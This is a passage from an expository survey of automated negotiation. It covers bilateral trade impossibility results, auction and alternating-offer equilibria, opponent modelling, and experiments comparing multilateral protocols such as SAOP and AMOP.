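A seller that knows the most a buyer would pay can calculate its best offer. Usually the seller has only a belief about that limit, such as that it lies between €1,000 and €1,400, and the buyer gains by making the limit look low. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no protocol can produce every worthwhile sale without delay under this kind of uncertainty.

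### What no protocol can achieve

The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller bargaining over a single indivisible item. Each knows what the item is worth to itself and treats the other's valuation as an independent random draw from a range in which every value is possible. The two ranges overlap, so the agents can't be sure in advance that a sale would be worthwhile. Both care only about their expected gain in money. Under these conditions, no protocol has an equilibrium with all of these properties:

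- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never when the seller values it more.
- Neither agent, knowing its own valuation, expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the negotiation puts in money.

The result covers haggling, auctions, mediation and free conversation because of an argument called the revelation principle. If some protocol had such an equilibrium, an operator could ask both agents for their valuations in private, work out the outcome their equilibrium strategies would have produced, and impose it. An agent that lied to the operator would get what it could have got in the original protocol by acting as if it had a different valuation, and in equilibrium that would not make it better off. A proof therefore only needs to rule out schemes in which agents report their valuations honestly.

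A proof by Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, shows where the operator's deficit comes from. The operator can remove any reason to lie by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. An agent's own report then has no effect on its price, so a lie can only cause a bad sale or prevent a good one. But each agent receives the full gain from the sale, which produces that gain only once, so the operator has to pay the difference. Entry fees can't cover this, because the buyer with the lowest value and the seller with the highest cost expect to gain too little from taking part to pay them. Any other honest and efficient scheme gives the agents the same expected gains, apart from a fixed fee, so it leaves the same deficit.

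If both agents discount the future at the same rate, extra rounds don't raise the theorem's limit on what they can gain, because a late sale is equivalent to one that takes place only with some probability.

Some situations fall outside the theorem. If the buyer's lowest possible value is at least the seller's highest possible cost, any fixed price between the two always produces a sale. Full efficiency can also be possible when the valuations are widely spaced. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces a sale in the only case where trade is worthwhile. If the values in between had even a small chance of occurring, full efficiency would again be impossible. Efficient trade may also be possible if the agents' valuations are correlated or, as *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) shows, if utility is not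 simply the item's value plus or minus the money paid.

Shared ownership can help, because an agent that may end up either buying or selling has less reason to exaggerate in one direction. In an example from Ausubel and colleagues, two partners whose valuations are equally likely to be anywhere in the same range can efficiently settle who buys out the other if neither owns more than about 79%. Competition also helps, since the efficiency loss in a market with m buyers and m sellers shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m².

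### One sale under different rules

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for €1,000 and 1 for €1,400. A sale creates a gain of g = v − c. Large gains need both a high value and a low cost, so they are rarer than small ones, and the probability density of a positive gain g is 1 − g. If every worthwhile sale took place, the expected gain, counting no sale as zero, would be

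∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

or about €67.

One of the simplest protocols lets the seller make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer:

1. The buyer accepts a price p with probability 1 − p, so the seller expects to gain (p − c)(1 − p).
2. This is highest at p = (1 + c)/2, halfway between the seller's cost and the highest possible value.
3. A sale then has probability (1 − c)/2. Buyers that accept have values between p and 1, so a completed sale creates an average gain of 3(1 − c)/4.
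4. Multiplying these gives 3(1 − c)²/8, which averages 1/8 over all possible costs. That is 75% of the maximum.

In a sealed-bid double auction, both agents name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4. The seller's formula follows from the buyer's:

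1. The bids are equally likely to be anywhere from 1/12 to 3/4, so an ask of a succeeds with probability 3/2 × (3/4 − a).
2. Successful bids average halfway between a and 3/4, which makes the average sale price 3a/4 + 3/16.
3. The seller therefore expects 3/2 × (3/4 − a) × (3a/4 + 3/16 − c), which is highest at a = 2c/3 + 1/4.

The buyer's formula follows from the seller's in the same way. The bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4, so the expected gain is the same integral taken from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or 84% of the maximum.

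*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) examines a protocol in which the operator sets a price in advance and the agents trade if both accept it. At a price of 1/2, they trade a quarter of the time and gain 1/2 on average when they do, so the expected gain is 1/8. The table also includes a broker that controls the sale and maximises its own profit.

| Rules | When the agents trade | Pairs that trade | Expected gain | Share of maximum |
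|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale (impossible) | v > c | 50% | €66.67 | 100% |
| Double auction, linear equilibrium | v − c ≥ 1/4 | 28% | €56.25 | 84% |
| Seller's single offer | v ≥ (1 + c)/2 | 25% | €50.00 | 75% |
| Price fixed at €1,200 | v ≥ 1/2 ≥ c | 25% | €50.00 | 75% |
| Broker | v − c ≥ 1/2 | 12.5% | €33.33 | 50% |

The seller gets two thirds of the gain when it makes the only offer and half when the operator fixes the price. The broker keeps half of the gain.

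No protocol has an equilibrium that beats the double auction's 84% in this example. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that completed sales must have an average gain of at least 1/2, whatever the rules. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average would be only 1/3, so some sales with small gains must be lost. The least wasteful way to raise the average is to drop all sales with a gain below some cutoff t. The remaining sales then have an average gain of (1 + 2t)/3, which reaches 1/2 when t is 1/4, the same cutoff as the auction's. This match depends on the uniform valuations. *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) showed that for most other beliefs the auction's equilibria fall short of the best possible result.

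Even with uniform valuations, the auction has many worse equilibria. If the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, and they never trade. In another equilibrium, both name 1/2 whenever they could profit at that price, which gives the same result as fixing the price at €1,200. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, whose results range from the best possible to no trade, and calls this discouraging for practical use. An operator of software agents could reduce the problem by publishing the linear formulas, since an agent that expects its opponent to follow them has no reason to deviate.

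The operator would also have to prevent the agents from negotiating again after a failed auction. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that in 7 of every 32 negotiations, the bids reveal a gain that is too small for the auction to allow a sale. Both agents would then want to reopen the talks, and if they expected to be able to, they would bid differently from the start.

### Delay and silence under alternating offers

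Under alternating offers, an agent can usually make another offer after a refusal, but each offer reveals information about its values. A seller that quickly names a low price shows that its cost is low, and the buyer may then hold out for even less. Asking a high price is weak evidence of a high cost, because a seller with a low cost can ask the same price. Waiting is stronger evidence, because a seller with a low cost has more to gain from the sale and so loses more by delaying it.

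Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, constructs an equilibrium in which agents signal by waiting. Either agent may open, and each may wait as long as it likes before making an offer. In one of Cramton's examples, the buyer's value is 0.4 and the seller's cost is 0.1, equivalent to €1,160 and €1,040 for the pump. If the agents can exchange messages almost instantly, the negotiation goes like this:

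1. Both agents wait, and each becomes more pessimistic about how much there is to gain. The seller speaks first, after the deal has lost about 26% of its value. The length of its wait reveals its cost.
2. The seller asks for €1,160. A buyer with a limit of at least €1,280 would accept at once.
3. This buyer refuses and waits until the deal has lost half of its remaining value, which reveals its limit.
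4. The buyer offers €1,100, midway between the two limits, and the seller accepts.

The sale creates a gain of €120, but after the delay it is worth only about €45. Every worthwhile sale eventually happens in this equilibrium, but the expected gain is only 6/64, which is 56% of the maximum. Some agents still prefer this equilibrium to the double auction, such as a seller with a cost above about €1,228, who rarely sells in the auction.

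Cramton stresses that this is only one of a continuum of equilibria. Ausubel and colleagues report that the best equilibria under alternating offers come arbitrarily close to the auction's 9/64 when valuations are uniform. But in some equilibria of a related protocol where only the seller makes offers, the chance of a sale falls towards zero as offers become more frequent. Knowing that two agents are rational and will alternate offers is therefore not enough to predict how much they will gain.

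When two agents take turns making offers and only one has private information, that agent may stop making serious offers, leaving the other to make all the real proposals. Ausubel and colleagues call this result the Silence Theorem. It applies to equilibria in which the informed agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the details of earlier rounds. When offers are frequent, the informed agent does better by waiting for the other's next offer than by revealing anything about itself. With uniform valuations, this happens when a round of delay reduces the deal's value by less than about 16%.

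### Using rough estimates of the opponent

In practice an agent may have rough estimates of its opponent's deadline and price limit. The 2001 model by Fatima and colleagues shows how an agent should use such estimates under alternating offers when each side keeps its own private. The buyer assigns a probability to each of two possible deadlines for the seller. It knows that the seller will concede as time passes, but not how quickly. The table gives the buyer's best strategy when it knows the seller's price limit.

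| Seller's possible deadlines | Buyer prefers a late agreement | Buyer prefers an early agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both before the buyer's | Concede late, and only up to the seller's limit | Offer the seller's limit at once and never more |
| One before and one after | Concede late, reaching the seller's limit by the first deadline and its own limit by its own deadline | Offer the seller's limit until the first deadline, then quickly go up to its own limit |
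| Both after the buyer's | Concede late, reaching its own limit at its own deadline | Offer its own limit at once |

As before, the agent with the later deadline gets the whole price surplus, because the other concedes up to its own limit before leaving.

If the buyer is also unsure of the seller's price limit, it has to decide which possible limit to offer. Suppose a buyer would pay up to €1,400 and the seller's limit is either €1,000 or €1,200. Offering no more than €1,000 saves €200 if the seller's limit is low but loses the deal if it is high. Ignoring any loss from delay, this is worthwhile only if the chance of the low limit is above 50%. If the high limit were €1,300, the threshold would fall to 25%, because offering €1,300 would gain the buyer only €100. In one of Fatima and colleagues' simulations, the threshold was about 65%, and it also fell when the possible limits were further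 apart.

Fatima and colleagues show that two agents using these strategies are certain to agree only if each gives the other's true limit a high enough probability to put it on the right side of its thresholds. Otherwise, a buyer that thinks €1,000 is the seller's more likely limit will miss a deal at €1,200 that would have suited both. The strategies are best replies to an opponent that concedes along a fixed curve, but the researchers left open whether they form an equilibrium. A seller that knew how the buyer was reasoning might try to influence the buyer's estimates.

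### Learning preferences from offers

An agent can improve its estimates of the other side's preferences during the talks by inferring them from the other side's offers, which is called opponent modelling. One method is to list several possible types of opponent and update the probability of each type after every move.

In the earlier negotiation between two MiCRO agents, for example, the seller began by asking for €1,400 with delivery in three weeks, then two weeks, then one. Suppose the buyer had considered two equally likely types of seller, one giving price a weight of 0.8 and delivery 0.2, the other with these weights reversed. Delivering a week earlier lowers the first type's utility by 0.1, while cutting the price by €100 lowers it by 0.2. For the second type, the losses are 0.4 and 0.05. If the buyer assumes that a seller chooses the concession with the smaller loss 80% of the time,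 the first cut in delivery time raises the probability that the seller cares more about price from 50% to 80%, and the second raises it to 94%.

A simpler method is to count how often the opponent changes its position on each issue and assume that it cares most about the issues where it changes least often. Here, too, the buyer would conclude that the seller cares mainly about price. Both methods assume that the opponent first concedes on the issues that matter least to it, so they can go wrong if it concedes on an important issue as a bluff. Counting can also mislead an agent when the opponent stalls by repeating an offer, because each repeat looks like further evidence that the issues in it matter.

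When agents negotiate over several issues, a model of the other side's values can help an agent find packages that are better for both. When price is the only issue, a model can help an agent avoid a breakdown, but otherwise it mainly helps that agent take a larger share. In simple scenarios a model may add little, as MiCRO's results at ANAC suggest.

Agents can't overcome the limit set by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem by modelling each other better, because the theorem already allows for everything that rational agents could learn from each other's moves. If a seller knows that the buyer will estimate the seller's cost from its offers, the seller has a reason to make offers that suggest a higher cost.

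### How much each protocol reveals

Mohammad proposes that an agent's score for a protocol combine the utility the agent gains over its reservation value with a measure of privacy, which falls as the other side learns more about the agent's preferences. The next table applies this idea to the single sale with uniform valuations. It assumes that each agent knows the other's equilibrium strategy and that both agree to the sale, except where noted.

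| Rules | What the buyer learns | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Price fixed at €1,200 | The cost is at most €1,200 | The value is at least €1,200 |
| Seller's single offer | The exact cost | The value is at least the price |
| Double auction | The exact cost | The exact value |
| Double auction, no sale and secret bids | A lower bound on the cost | An upper bound on the value |

Although bids in the double auction are sealed, each agent can work out the other's bid from the midpoint price. Suppose a buyer with a value of €1,320 bids €1,246.67 and the agents trade at €1,200. The seller's ask must have been as far below €1,200 as the bid was above it, at €1,153.33, which corresponds to a cost of €1,080. Revealing costs and values this way could be a serious drawback for firms that expect to trade again. Fixing the price reveals much less but lowers efficiency by nine percentage points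 in this example.

Alternating offers of complete packages help agents model their opponents over several issues, because each new package shows something about how the sender trades one issue against another. Repeated offers add little. Sending several packages at once provides more data per round, and an agent using the WAR strategy under TAU even reveals which outcomes beat its reservation value. If the agents negotiate each issue separately, their offers show how much they will concede on each one but little about which issue matters more. Designers who want efficient packages therefore have to accept some loss of privacy, unless the agents can give their preferences to a mediator that discloses only the result.

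### When beliefs are wrong

An agent's mistaken belief about the other side's limit can hurt or help the other side. In the protocol where the seller makes a single offer, suppose buyers' limits go up to €1,400. If the seller thinks they go up to €1,480, it asks for too much, and the expected combined gain falls from €50 to about €38. If it thinks they stop at €1,320, it asks for too little, and the expected combined gain rises to more than €57. Either mistake costs the seller about €3.50 on average, but when the seller underestimates the limits, the buyer gains more than the seller loses.

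*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) finds a similar pattern in the double auction. The paper's agents think only one or two steps ahead, as experiments suggest many people do in an unfamiliar game. A level-1 agent assumes its opponent names a price at random between 0 and 1, and a level-2 agent assumes its opponent is at level 1.

| Both agents | Buyer's bid | Seller's ask | Gain needed for a sale | Pairs that trade |
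|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2v/3 | 2c/3 + 1/3 | 1/2 | 12.5% |
| In equilibrium | 2v/3 + 1/12 | 2c/3 + 1/4 | 1/4 | 28% |
| Level 2 | 2v/3 + 1/9 | 2c/3 + 2/9 | 1/6 | 35% |

Level-1 agents are too optimistic about each other's prices, so they bargain too hard and achieve only half of the possible gain. Level-2 agents expect a tougher opponent than they face, and they achieve more than 90% of the possible gain. They can exceed the theorem's limit of 84% because it assumes correct beliefs. But each agent could earn more by bargaining a little harder, so the advantage might not last if the agents learn from experience.

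An operator can protect level-1 agents by asking for their valuations and applying the equilibrium outcome to their reports. The agents then trade if the reported gain is at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c)/3 + 1/6. A level-1 agent still expects its opponent's report to be a random number between 0 and 1, and this time it is right, because honest reports are spread evenly over that range. It therefore reports honestly, and the agents achieve 84% of the possible gain. For level-2 agents, the same change would make the outcome worse. Protocols that are equivalent in equilibrium can therefore give very different results when agents hold wrong beliefs, and which protocol is better depends on what the agents get wrong.

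With a fixed price, the agents' beliefs have no effect, because each agent only needs to compare the price with its own limit. McAfee proved that if the median buyer's value is higher than the median seller's cost, any price between the two achieves at least half of the possible gain. To set such a price, the operator needs a reasonable estimate of the medians. In the pump example, fixing the price at €1,320 instead of €1,200 would reduce the expected gain from €50 to €32.

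## Joint agreements among three or more agents

Some deals need at least three agents. Endriss describes three agents sitting in a circle with one item each. Each holds its second choice, while its left-hand neighbour holds its favourite and its right-hand neighbour holds the item it likes least. Any swap between two of them would give one agent the item it likes least, so that agent would refuse. If all three pass their items to the right, each gets its favourite.

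Alternating offers can be extended to agreements among three or more agents by letting the agents take turns proposing and requiring everyone to accept. But the extended protocol no longer has the single predicted outcome that made Rubinstein's two-agent analysis so useful.

### Why a third agent changes the theory

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, have €300 left over from a joint purchase. They take turns, in that order, proposing how to divide it, and a proposal takes effect only if the other two firms accept it. There is no deadline, but each round of delay reduces the money's value by 10% (d = 0.9).

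The economist Avner Shaked showed that with three agents and d of at least 1/2, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce any division at all. *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) sets out the construction. Suppose the firms expect to get €100 each:

1. Every firm proposes equal shares and accepts any offer that gives it at least €90, which is what €100 in the next round is worth now.
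2. If a proposer asks for more than €100, expectations change before the others reply. All three now expect the whole €300 to go to one of the other firms, chosen from those the proposer has offered less than €150. There is always at least one, because the proposer is keeping some of the money.
3. The chosen firm refuses, since €300 in the next round is worth €270 now. The proposer ends up with nothing.

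If A asks for €200 and offers the others €50 each, B refuses and then proposes to keep everything. A and C accept, because if either later asked for more, another agent would refuse and propose to keep everything in the same way. The same threats can sustain a division that gives A all €300 from the start.

With only two firms, the threat would fail. B could gain at most €270 by refusing, so A could offer it €271 and keep €29. With three firms, A might have to offer B and C €270 each, or €540 in total. More agents make the problem worse, because a proposer has to satisfy all of them. With five agents, the threats work whenever d is at least 1/4. Programs that reply in milliseconds have a d close to 1, so almost any of them could face this problem.

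One way to restore a single prediction is to assume that agents ignore the date and all earlier offers. The firms then divide the money in the proportions 1 : d : d². Kaptein's *A Survey on Multilateral Negotiation Models with Alternating Offers Protocol* suggests that this assumption is rather restrictive for practical use. The assumption also excludes MiCRO and every strategy that imitates or models an opponent.

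A deadline works too, but the result can be lopsided. If the rules allow three offers, C makes the last one and takes everything. B would therefore have to offer C €270 in round 2, keeping €30. In round 1, A offers B €27 and C €243, and keeps €30.

### Letting a satisfied agent leave

Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, studied another way of extending Rubinstein's game. In their procedure, an agent that accepts its share takes it and leaves, while the others continue to divide the rest. Suppose A offers B and C the same amount, y:

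1. If C accepts and B refuses, A and B are left with €300 − y, and B makes the next offer.
2. They are now in Rubinstein's two-agent game, so B would get (300 − y)/(1 + d) in the next round, which is worth d(300 − y)/(1 + d) now.
3. A has to offer B that much and no more. Setting y equal to it gives y = 300d/(1 + 2d), or about €96, which leaves A with about €107.

B can no longer expect the whole €300 as a reward for refusing, because C has already left with part of it.

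The table compares the divisions under different rules. In the last row, which comes from *Hot Seat*, if a proposal is refused, the other agents lose nothing, but the proposer has a 10% chance of being out of the game.

| Rules | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must accept, no deadline | anything | anything | anything |
| The same, but agents ignore earlier offers | €110.70 | €99.63 | €89.67 |
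| Everyone must accept, three offers at most | €30.00 | €27.00 | €243.00 |
| Agents can accept and leave | €107.14 | €96.43 | €96.43 |
| Only a refused proposer risks elimination | €94.91 | €99.63 | €105.46 |

The elimination rule still has many equilibria, including some in which the agents refuse every offer until only one of them is left. But each agent's expected share is the same in every equilibrium, and the first proposer gets the least. *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* compares this to forming a government. After Belgium's 2019 election, the party with the most votes had the first chance to build a coalition, and the other parties eventually formed one without it.

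Letting agents leave once their share is agreed leads to a single equilibrium only under some rules. In *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, Suh and Wen (2003) have agents meet in pairs. One agent in each pair leaves with an agreed share, and the other goes on to the next meeting. This produces a single equilibrium, which tends towards the Nash bargaining solution. In a companion paper, *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Protocol* (2003), the agents also bargain over who leaves, and if they are patient enough there are several equilibria, some of them wasteful. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, found that there are also several equilibria when agents can leave but each learns only its own share of an offer.

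The option to leave also has a more basic limit. It helps least with deals that need every agent's consent, because the money may not exist until everyone has agreed. *A Comment on "Multilateral Bargaining"* (Maurya, 2015) shows that Krishna and Serrano's analysis doesn't apply in that case, and gives the examples of a company bargaining with several unions and a developer buying adjoining plots of land. If the three firms were planning a shared warehouse that needed all of them, A could not pay C out of the savings until B had also agreed.

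### What counts as a concession to several agents

Another approach is to require concessions, as the monotonic concession protocol does for two agents. Endriss extends this protocol to larger groups, and the talks still fail if nobody concedes in a round. But the agents agree only when one of them makes an offer that all the others like at least as much as their own offers.

The difficulty is in defining a concession, because a new offer can be better for B and worse for C. Endriss compares seven definitions.

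| Type of concession | What the new offer must do | Must the talks end? | Can some agent always concede? | Can the other agents check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Benefit every other agent | yes | no | yes |
| Weak | Benefit at least one other agent | no | yes | if they report their gains |
| Pareto | Benefit at least one and harm none | yes | no | if they report their gains and losses |
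| Utilitarian | Raise the sum of the others' utilities | yes | yes | no |
| Egalitarian | Raise the lowest of the others' utilities | yes | no | no |
| Nash | Raise the product of the others' utilities | yes | if all utilities are positive | no |
| Egocentric | Be worse for the agent making it | yes | yes | no |

Suppose the three firms have to put the warehouse in one of their home cities. Each values its own city at 1 and the other two at 0.4, and each begins by proposing its own. If A switches to B's city, B gains but C does not, so the switch is not a strong concession. It is not an egalitarian one either, because C's utility remains at 0.4. The same is true of every other switch, so under either definition the talks would fail even if all the firms were willing to switch.

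The weak definition allows A to switch, but A could then alternate between B's city and C's city forever, since each switch benefits one of them. A Pareto concession is possible here. With three agents, the Pareto definition rarely blocks everyone, because it does so only if each agent prefers another's current offer to its own but would harm the third agent by switching to it.

Endriss considers these deadlocks arguably worse than endless talks. A designer can stop endless talks by making the definition stricter, but can remove a deadlock only by loosening it. Enforcement is also a problem because agents usually know only their own utilities. An agent that doesn't benefit from a supposed strong concession can object, but no agent can tell from its own preferences whether the others' total utility has risen. None of the seven definitions prevents both endless talks and deadlocks while letting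 the other agents check each move.

Zeuthen's rule for deciding who concedes is also hard to extend. One version compares each agent's own offer with the worst current offer for that agent. In an example from Endriss, three offers are the only possible outcomes:

| | A's offer | B's offer | C's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to A | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Utility to B | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Utility to C | 9 | 5 | 10 |

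A would lose at most 2 of its 10 by giving way, so its risk figure is 0.2. B and C both have risk figures of 0.5, so A has to concede, even though every agent values A's offer at 9 or more. If A switches to B's offer, A's figure falls to zero while the others stay at 0.5, so the rule still requires A to concede.

Requiring the agent whose offer has the smallest product of utilities to concede would work better here, because A's offer has a product of 810 and the others' offers have products of only 400. But this rule no longer guarantees the outcome with the largest product. Endriss gives a case in which an offer with a product of 45 satisfies everyone, while two offers with products of 80 do not. Endriss calls the case somewhat unrealistic because two of the agents didn't begin with their favourite outcomes.

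The one-step protocol, in which every agent submits one proposal and the proposal with the largest product of the agents' utilities wins, extends to any number of agents without these problems. But it still requires someone to know every agent's utilities.

### SAOP and AMOP with three agents

*Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) describes two protocols that regulate when agents make offers but not what they offer, so neither needs a definition of a concession.

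In the stacked alternating offers protocol (SAOP), each agent in turn accepts the latest offer, replaces it with a new one or walks away. A new offer cancels any acceptances of the previous one. The agents reach a deal when everyone except the agent who made the offer has accepted it, and the talks fail if anyone walks away.

In the alternating multiple offers protocol (AMOP), every agent first makes an offer. All the agents then vote on each offer in turn, including their own. The first offer that every agent accepts becomes the agreement. If none succeeds, a new round begins. No agent can walk away, so one that wants no deal has to keep voting against every offer until the deadline.

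Suppose three agents accept anything worth at least 0.6 to them, and the following offers are possible:

| Offer | Utility to A | Utility to B | Utility to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Under SAOP, the negotiation could go like this:

1. A proposes P.
2. B rejects P by proposing Q.
3. C accepts Q.
4. A rejects Q by proposing R, which cancels C's acceptance.
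5. B and C accept R.

Under AMOP, A, B and C might begin by proposing P, Q and S. B votes against P and A votes against Q, but everyone accepts S. The agents need twelve moves, compared with six under SAOP, but the outcome has a social welfare of 2.2 instead of 2.0. Under SAOP, C never proposed S because it accepted the other agents' offers. The example favors AMOP, however, because C's first offer happens to suit everyone.

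AMOP's extra moves become a heavier burden as the group grows. A full round with n agents takes n offers and n² votes, so ten agents need 110 moves, compared with ten in SAOP. But the votes let each agent see who rejected its offer. If only one agent did, the proposer can change the terms that agent is likely to care about and leave the rest alone.

The order of turns can matter under both protocols. Festen (2018), in *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols*, points out that the first agent under SAOP can steer the talks, while the last has more information when it acts. AMOP reduces this imbalance by having every agent make an offer before the voting. But if two offers would both pass, the one voted on first wins, and agents that vote later can see how the others voted. Festen suggests that, ideally, the agents would submit their offers in sealed envelopes,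 vote on all of them in one round and see the votes only afterwards.

Dave de Jonge and Carles Sierra's unstructured communication protocol lets any agent make or withdraw an offer at any time. An agent accepts another's offer by repeating it, and the agents reach an agreement once all of them have proposed the same thing. Like AMOP, the protocol allows several offers to be open at once, but it also lets agents stay silent. Aydoğan and colleagues consider it closer to human negotiation but harder to program for, because an agent has to decide when to speak and can't tell whether a silent agent is thinking or has left.

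Some evidence suggests that taking turns can work with larger groups. In *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information*, Zheng, Dai and colleagues (2013) used a protocol close to SAOP but without the option to walk away. On its turn, an agent averages everyone's latest offers and proposes the closest outcome that meets its own current target. Zheng and colleagues proved that if an agreement exists with some room to spare, this method finds one, provided that the issues are continuous, the utility functions are concave and the agents keep conceding towards their reservation values.

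| Agents | Average rounds to agreement | Joint utility as a share of the Nash solution's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.1 | 93% |
| 3 | 86.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 94.7 | 88% |
| 7 | 95.5 | 88% |
| 9 | 96.7 | 90% |

Going from three agents to nine added only about ten rounds, perhaps partly because the strategy in these tests tied concessions to time. In another simulation, with five agents that matched each other's concessions, one agent stopped conceding partway through. The others noticed within a few steps and stopped too, so they missed a deal that all five would have accepted. Zheng and colleagues argue that the threat of such a breakdown gives each agent a reason to keep conceding. But one faulty or stubborn agent can also ruin the talks for everyone.

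### A clear win for SAOP

Aydoğan and colleagues compared SAOP and AMOP using three copies of the same simple agent. At time t, measured from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, each agent's target utility was 1 − √t, which is the conceder rule with β = 2 and a reservation value of zero. (Their paper describes t as the time remaining, but the target would then rise as the deadline approached.) Each agent proposed a random outcome whose utility was within 0.05 of its target.

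The agents had three minutes to negotiate in GENIUS. The ten scenarios each had between 216 and 2,304 outcomes. The first five were cooperative, with many outcomes that suited everyone, and the other five were competitive. Each scenario ran ten times for each of the six ways to order the agents, for a total of 600 negotiations per protocol.

| Scenario | Welfare, SAOP | Welfare, AMOP | Product of utilities, SAOP | Product of utilities, AMOP |
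|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | 2.44 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 2.01 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.38 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 2.53 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.89 | 2.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 1.90 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1.73 | 1.59 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 2.11 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 2.03 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

SAOP produced higher welfare and outcomes closer to the Nash solution in every scenario. Its average lead in welfare was 0.23 in the cooperative scenarios and 0.13 in the competitive ones.

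Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that AMOP lost because voting takes time. In three minutes, the agents completed about 15,000 rounds under SAOP but only 3,000 under AMOP. A round has three moves under SAOP and twelve under AMOP, so the agents made about 45,000 moves under SAOP and 36,000 under AMOP. They moved at similar speeds, but three quarters of their moves under AMOP were votes.

They also suggest that AMOP's agents had less time to explore the possible outcomes, but 9,000 offers should have been plenty for a space of at most 2,304. A more likely problem is that the agents lowered their targets so quickly at the start. A target of 1 − √t falls to 0.9 in the first 1.8 seconds. If the rounds were evenly spaced, the agents had about 150 rounds under SAOP to find an outcome that good for everyone, and only 30 under AMOP. By the time the AMOP agents had made as many offers as the SAOP agents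 made in those 1.8 seconds, they were willing to settle for less.

The agents also made no use of AMOP's main advantage. Their targets depended only on time and they chose their offers at random, so they learned nothing from the votes. The experiment measured the overhead of voting without giving the agents any way to benefit from the votes.

### A narrow win for AMCP

Festen tested more sophisticated agents and got the opposite result. Festen's thesis compares SAOP with the alternating multi-offer consensus protocol (AMCP), which has the same sequence of offers and votes as AMOP. The agents were Atlas3, ParsAgent and RandomDance, the top three for individual utility at ANAC in 2015. Their designers had written them for SAOP, and Festen adapted them for AMCP.

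All the negotiations used GENIUS's Railway domain, which has eight issues and 655,360 outcomes. The issues affect each other's value, so agents can't simply rank all the outcomes. Festen expected this to make them rely more on the information the protocol provided. An agent could face copies of itself, so there were 27 ways to assign the three agents to the three sets of preferences. Festen ran each line-up 37 times, for 999 negotiations per protocol. Each negotiation had a three-minute limit, and failure gave a utility of zero.

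Every negotiation ended in agreement. Festen measured how far each outcome fell short of three ideal solutions, so lower figures are better. The comparison with the Nash solution uses the product of the agents' utilities. The comparison with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives agents gains in proportion to the most each could gain, uses the sum of their utilities. The comparison with the egalitarian solution uses the utility of the worst-off agent.

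| Shortfall from | SAOP | AMCP | Difference between the averages | Paired difference in the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 0.1179 | 0.1154 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 0.2177 | 0.2117 | 0.0060 | 0.0030 |
| Egalitarian solution | 0.2052 | 0.2034 | 0.0018 | 0.0025 |

AMCP came out ahead on all three measures, but only just. Festen had expected SAOP to do better on the sum of utilities.

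The paired differences in the last column contain an error. The thesis defines each as the average of the absolute differences between matching negotiations. This average can't be smaller than the difference between the two protocols' averages, because taking absolute values stops differences in opposite directions from cancelling out. Yet the Kalai–Smorodinsky row has a paired difference of 0.0030 and a difference between averages of 0.0060. Elsewhere, the thesis treats the paired figures as AMCP's average improvement. If they were, they would equal the differences between the averages, apart from rounding, but none of them does.

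Festen reports that all three differences are highly significant, with p-values far below 0.001. If the tests also used absolute differences, they could have given this result even if neither protocol was better. The 999 pairs are also repeats of only 27 line-ups in a single domain, so even tests on the correct figures would provide little evidence about whether AMCP would do better with other agents or in other domains.

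The figures for speed also conflict. Festen reports an average of 141 offers per second under SAOP and 43.1 under AMCP, with agreement after about 150 and 147 seconds. At those rates, an average negotiation would involve about 21,000 offers under SAOP and 6,300 under AMCP, but the thesis gives averages of 2,006 and 762, and medians of 125 and 48. Festen may have counted offers in two different ways, or one set of figures may be wrong.

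In both sets, the agents made fewer offers under AMCP, probably because it allowed only about a third as many offers per second and they took almost the same time to agree under both protocols. Festen concludes that the offers under AMCP were of higher quality, but the agents would have made fewer of them even if they were no better.

### Why the results differ

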